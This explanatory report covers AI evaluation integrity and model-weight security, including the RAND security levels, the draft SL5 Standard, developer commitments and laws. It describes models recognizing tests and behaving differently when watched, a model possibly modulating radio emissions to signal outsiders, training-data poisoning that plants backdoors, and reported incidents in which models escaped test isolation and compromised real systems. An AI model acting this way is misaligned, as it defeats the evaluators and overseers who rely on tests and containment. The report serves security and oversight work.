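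The hardest case is a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. Attestation doesn't protect against this, since the same weights produce both the good behavior in the test and the bad behavior afterward. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model may still recognize a question it has never seen as the kind that testers ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists as a priority tests that still work when a model can recognize them.

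Access to a model's internals might help, because activations could reveal that the model has recognized a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. This is the best argument for accepting the slowdown found in Pour Demain's test, although that test measured only speed and didn't try to detect deception.

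Attested answers could also provide evidence from real use. In the Cambridge design, a user who gets a dangerous answer can show a regulator her prompt, the answer and the signed statement that connects them to the audited weights. The provider couldn't dismiss the answer as fake or attribute it to a different model. An auditor could collect the same kind of evidence by using the service as an ordinary customer and asking typical questions.

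## Weight-security standards and what they require

Attested audits are still at the pilot stage, so people who rely on a published safety score usually have to trust the developer's security too. Standards and laws now describe what that security should involve. Much of their vocabulary comes from a report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out who might steal a model's weights, how they might do it, and what it would take to stop them.

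### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. These include exploiting outdated software, cracking passwords, finding a less secure copy of the file, bribing an employee, getting a spy hired and breaking into the building with weapons. RAND found real examples of most of the methods. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

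The report sorts attackers by their resources into five operational capacity (OC) groups, OC1 to OC5. Experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each group was to succeed with each attack method, usually against a technology company with ordinary defenses. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the first three groups but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. SL1 should therefore stop OC1 attackers, SL2 should stop OC2 attackers, and so on.

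| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
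| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, supervision of everyone with physical access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

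The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production. Attacks published since then on AMD and Intel processors make it a weaker barrier than it may have seemed, especially against a state that can get someone into the building. SL4 doesn't depend on it alone, because its other layers of security should still protect the weights if one fails.

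RAND considered only theft and other ways of copying a model, not integrity, so a high security level doesn't necessarily mean that a company can prevent tampering. Some measures help with both problems. Requiring several people's approval makes it harder for one employee to copy or change the weights. SL3 also calls for frequent comparisons between running systems and a trusted configuration, which could reveal an intruder's changes. Other measures help only against theft. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave a server wouldn't stop someone from flipping 25 bits inside it.

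### The SL5 Standard

RAND concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues from the SL5 Task Force began turning RAND's outline into detailed requirements. The task force is a nonprofit effort that brings together AI companies, data-center operators, chip makers and government specialists. The draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and appeared as a paper in May. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

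The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. It keeps the catalog's wording and adds stricter requirements for AI. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine the supply chain, five the purchase of equipment and services, five system integrity, and four access control. Physical protection and staff have three each, and configuration, device identification and insider-threat programs have one each.

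All of these take a long time to prepare, so the task force started with them. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It is planning for attackers equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

The SL5 Standard aims to protect more than RAND's report does. It covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality, along with research code and the data that go into and come out of a model. But it applies to fewer kinds of use. RAND considered training, research, internal use, public APIs and copies on a customer's own machines (the case for which OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest). The SL5 Standard covers only training, research and internal use, on a network with no connection to the outside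 world.

A public chatbot can't run on such a network. To serve the same model to the public, a company would need another copy of the weights on less isolated machines, and an attacker would probably go after that copy. The standard is mainly meant for a company whose AI does most of the company's research, making its best models more valuable for internal use than as products. Most published safety scores describe models served to customers, and RAND had already called for more research on how to reach SL5 while providing such services.

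### Controls on networks and chips

Under the standard, a company would keep its most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines within the closed network. Each enclave would occupy a single site. Only code that the company had tested and signed could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. AI models could still run their own research experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves.

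The hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. Suppose that a model's weights fill 1 terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and the limit is 1 megabit per second. Copying all of them would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 93 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, because it depends on the size of the model and on the company's threat model.

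The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the service has to send. A busy service that produced a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief who disguised the weights as answers could copy the terabyte in less than three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

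The standard also requires AI chips to have protections that current products don't offer. Data would reach the chip encrypted. The chip would block the host computer's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the data, do its calculations and encrypt the results before letting the host read that memory again. The host couldn't override this, even with full administrative control. A malicious hypervisor, such as the one in the Fabricked attack, could still take over the virtual machine, but the weights there would be encrypted and the virtual machine wouldn't hold the key.

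Even a chip that runs only signed programs could leak weights. A compromised host might run several approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that moves the weights somewhere the host can read. To prevent this, the chip's firmware could check the order of operations. Alternatively, the company could combine the operations into larger programs and verify that these don't leak data, either alone or in sequence.

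Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of the standard because they depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, whereas the standard calls for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data. For example, a chip might erase its memory when it detects an intrusion. Companies would have to ask for these features before manufacturers finalize a design, and it isn't clear that suitable chips will exist in time.

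### Buildings, staff and suppliers

The machines would be in rooms that follow ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for places that handle highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and each entrance has two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee.

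Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is doing. The standard therefore requires shielded rooms, and shielded racks for machines that handle the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary the signals deliberately to communicate with someone outside.

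Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. Employees would complete a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the top two levels would also go through interviews. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. The company would screen them again every 13 months.

A private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can, so the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Restrictive laws in some states could also make it difficult to monitor staff. The draft names California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, as one such state.

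Most of the supply-chain controls refer to existing NIST guidance on screening suppliers, avoiding counterfeits and inspecting parts. For AI chips, the company would also test a sample before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Manufacturers would have to guard against tampering in the factory, because a backdoor in the chip could bypass every other control.

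The standard also treats outside data as a supply-chain risk, since poisoned training data could plant a backdoor in a model. New data would stay in a separate area until software had screened it, and employees would review at least a sample of whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet detect data-poisoning attacks reliably.

This screening also applies to the data and prompts used in outside safety tests. Refusal tests often include jailbreak attempts, which the software is meant to catch, so a company's reviewers could end up reading an auditor's secret questions.

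### Theft, tampering and outside evidence

The table groups the standard's controls by whether they prevent theft, prevent tampering or help outsiders check a company's claims. This grouping is based on how each control works and doesn't come from the standard itself.

| Control | Makes theft harder? | Makes tampering harder? | Gives outsiders evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network and Weight Enclaves | Yes | Yes | No |
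| Limit on outgoing data | Yes | No | No |
| Signed code only | Yes | Yes, for code | Only if the company shares its attestation logs |
| Chip attestation | Yes, if the owner withholds data from chips that fail | Yes, for firmware and settings | Possibly |
| Memory that the host can't reach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encrypted links between chips | Yes | Yes, by detecting changes | No |
| Physical tamper protection | Yes | Yes | No |
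| Shielded rooms and racks | Yes | No | No |
| Approval by two people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff screening and monitoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspection and testing of parts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Screening of outside data | Partly | Partly | No |

The standard includes attestation mainly so that someone sending sensitive data to a chip can first check the chip's identity and firmware. An outsider couldn't query the chip directly, because the network has no outside connections. The company could still export and publish signed reports, but the standard doesn't require it to.

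The 43 controls include a signing requirement for code, but none specifically requires a company to hash or sign the weights, which is what model-signing tools do. NIST's full catalog has a general control on information integrity that later versions of the standard could apply to weights.

Two-person approval also leaves a gap, because the company decides which actions need it and the standard emphasizes operations on weights and encryption keys. An employee acting alone could still make a change like xAI's edits to Grok's prompt, unless the company had chosen to require approval for prompt changes.

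The company would also certify its own secure rooms, through its chief security officer or a site manager. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### What developers have promised

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the delay was mainly to improve the company's security and alignment, which it had judged inadequate for the next generation of models. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

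Leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of this length sets Anthropic back against its competitors and is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. But Amodei didn't define the new standard or refer to RAND's levels in his explanation, so outsiders can't tell how secure the weights were in November or whether the company has met its goal.

Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal concerned misuse of its models, not theft of their weights. The public can see when the company changes or completes a goal, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has succeeded.

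OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, executives approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure research environments and expand monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November, frontier training was running without live internet access and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures mostly keep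 a model from escaping or attacking other systems, but they would also make it harder for a thief to send the weights out over the internet.

Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more explicitly. In 2025, Nevo, who was also first author on RAND's report, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that DeepMind's plans were too weak. For models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned SL2, which isn't designed to stop criminal groups or insiders. Nevo found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for comparable models. DeepMind has since revised its framework, so this criticism of its plans may be partly out of date.

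### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's OC3. They also agree to measures such as keeping an internal register of every copy of unreleased weights, and they report on their safeguards to the EU's AI Office, which may therefore get evidence that the public doesn't.

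California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. But the law doesn't set a security level, and a company may remove details from the published version to protect its security. Companies have to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

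SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them. This gives a company a reason to be careful about what it claims, even though customers can't check the claims.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy both sets of rules. Its risk processes cover OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments go further and require developers, and companies that host models or build products on them, to secure the systems they control. Including hosts would matter for open models, which often run on machines the developer does not control.

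More detailed rules for data centers may follow in the United States. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and looks for gaps in their security. The draft isn't binding, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that government contracts may eventually require it, as they already do with SP 800-53. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely require adequate protection against leaking radio signals, except in classified settings. Like the SL5 Task Force, FAI recommends building on NIST's existing catalog.

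### Safety cases and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behavior. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

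These guidelines address the risks of training. Even a convincing case that a training run was safe wouldn't show that customers later use the system evaluators tested. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. If each review recorded hashes of the weights, prompts and settings, reviewers at the next stage could confirm that they were assessing the same system.

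System cards sometimes acknowledge that a model's results in testing may differ from those in production. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 warned that production results might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt, but it gave readers no way to measure the difference.

Companies can also be wrong about the machines that run their tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration mistake in another company's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to an operational security failure.

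In a similar incident that month, OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation controls during internal tests, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models.

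A model that can break out of a test environment might also be able to change the test's files or scores, so an evaluator can't assume that the infrastructure is intact. Both companies had turned off or reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is a sensible way to test for dangerous capabilities, but the results describe a different system from the one customers use. A system card could make the difference clear by stating which weights and safeguards the evaluators tested, who could change the machines during the test, and what the company changed before release.

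### The dispute over internal security and SL5

Some people think a company can secure its models well enough without outside checks. Publishing the details of a defense can help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies have information they can't responsibly share. Some of RAND's experts even thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker. If they are right, a company could protect its weights at moderate cost and in private.

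Nevo doubts that companies will do enough without outside pressure, because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign government planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. RAND adds that one security team's unusual view of the risks can affect people far outside the company, so it wanted companies and governments to have shared terms for discussing security.

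When a company makes public claims about a model's behavior, customers also need evidence that the weights it tested are the ones in use. Private security may well keep the weights safe, but if only the company can confirm that they match, customers have no more evidence of this at SL4 than at SL1.

SL5 faces objections about cost, timing and practicality. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that companies on their current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The standard could also make it impractical to train one model across several data centers, because Weight Enclaves can't connect directly over a network and would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

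The task force and Nevo both answer that companies should prepare now and decide later whether to use SL5. Buildings and chips take years to develop, but preparing them doesn't commit a company to working under SL5's restrictions. This is a good answer to worries about lost productivity, though somebody still has to pay for the preparation. It doesn't answer the RAND experts who believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The small pilot facilities Nevo proposes, which would run models but not train them, would at least let government hackers test the idea before anyone spent tens of billions.

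A company at any security level, not just SL5, could check that its service uses the evaluated weights by recording a hash of them during the evaluation and letting a trusted outsider compare it with the weights on its servers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If their access included the machines that serve customers, they could make this comparison without publishing anything useful to a thief.
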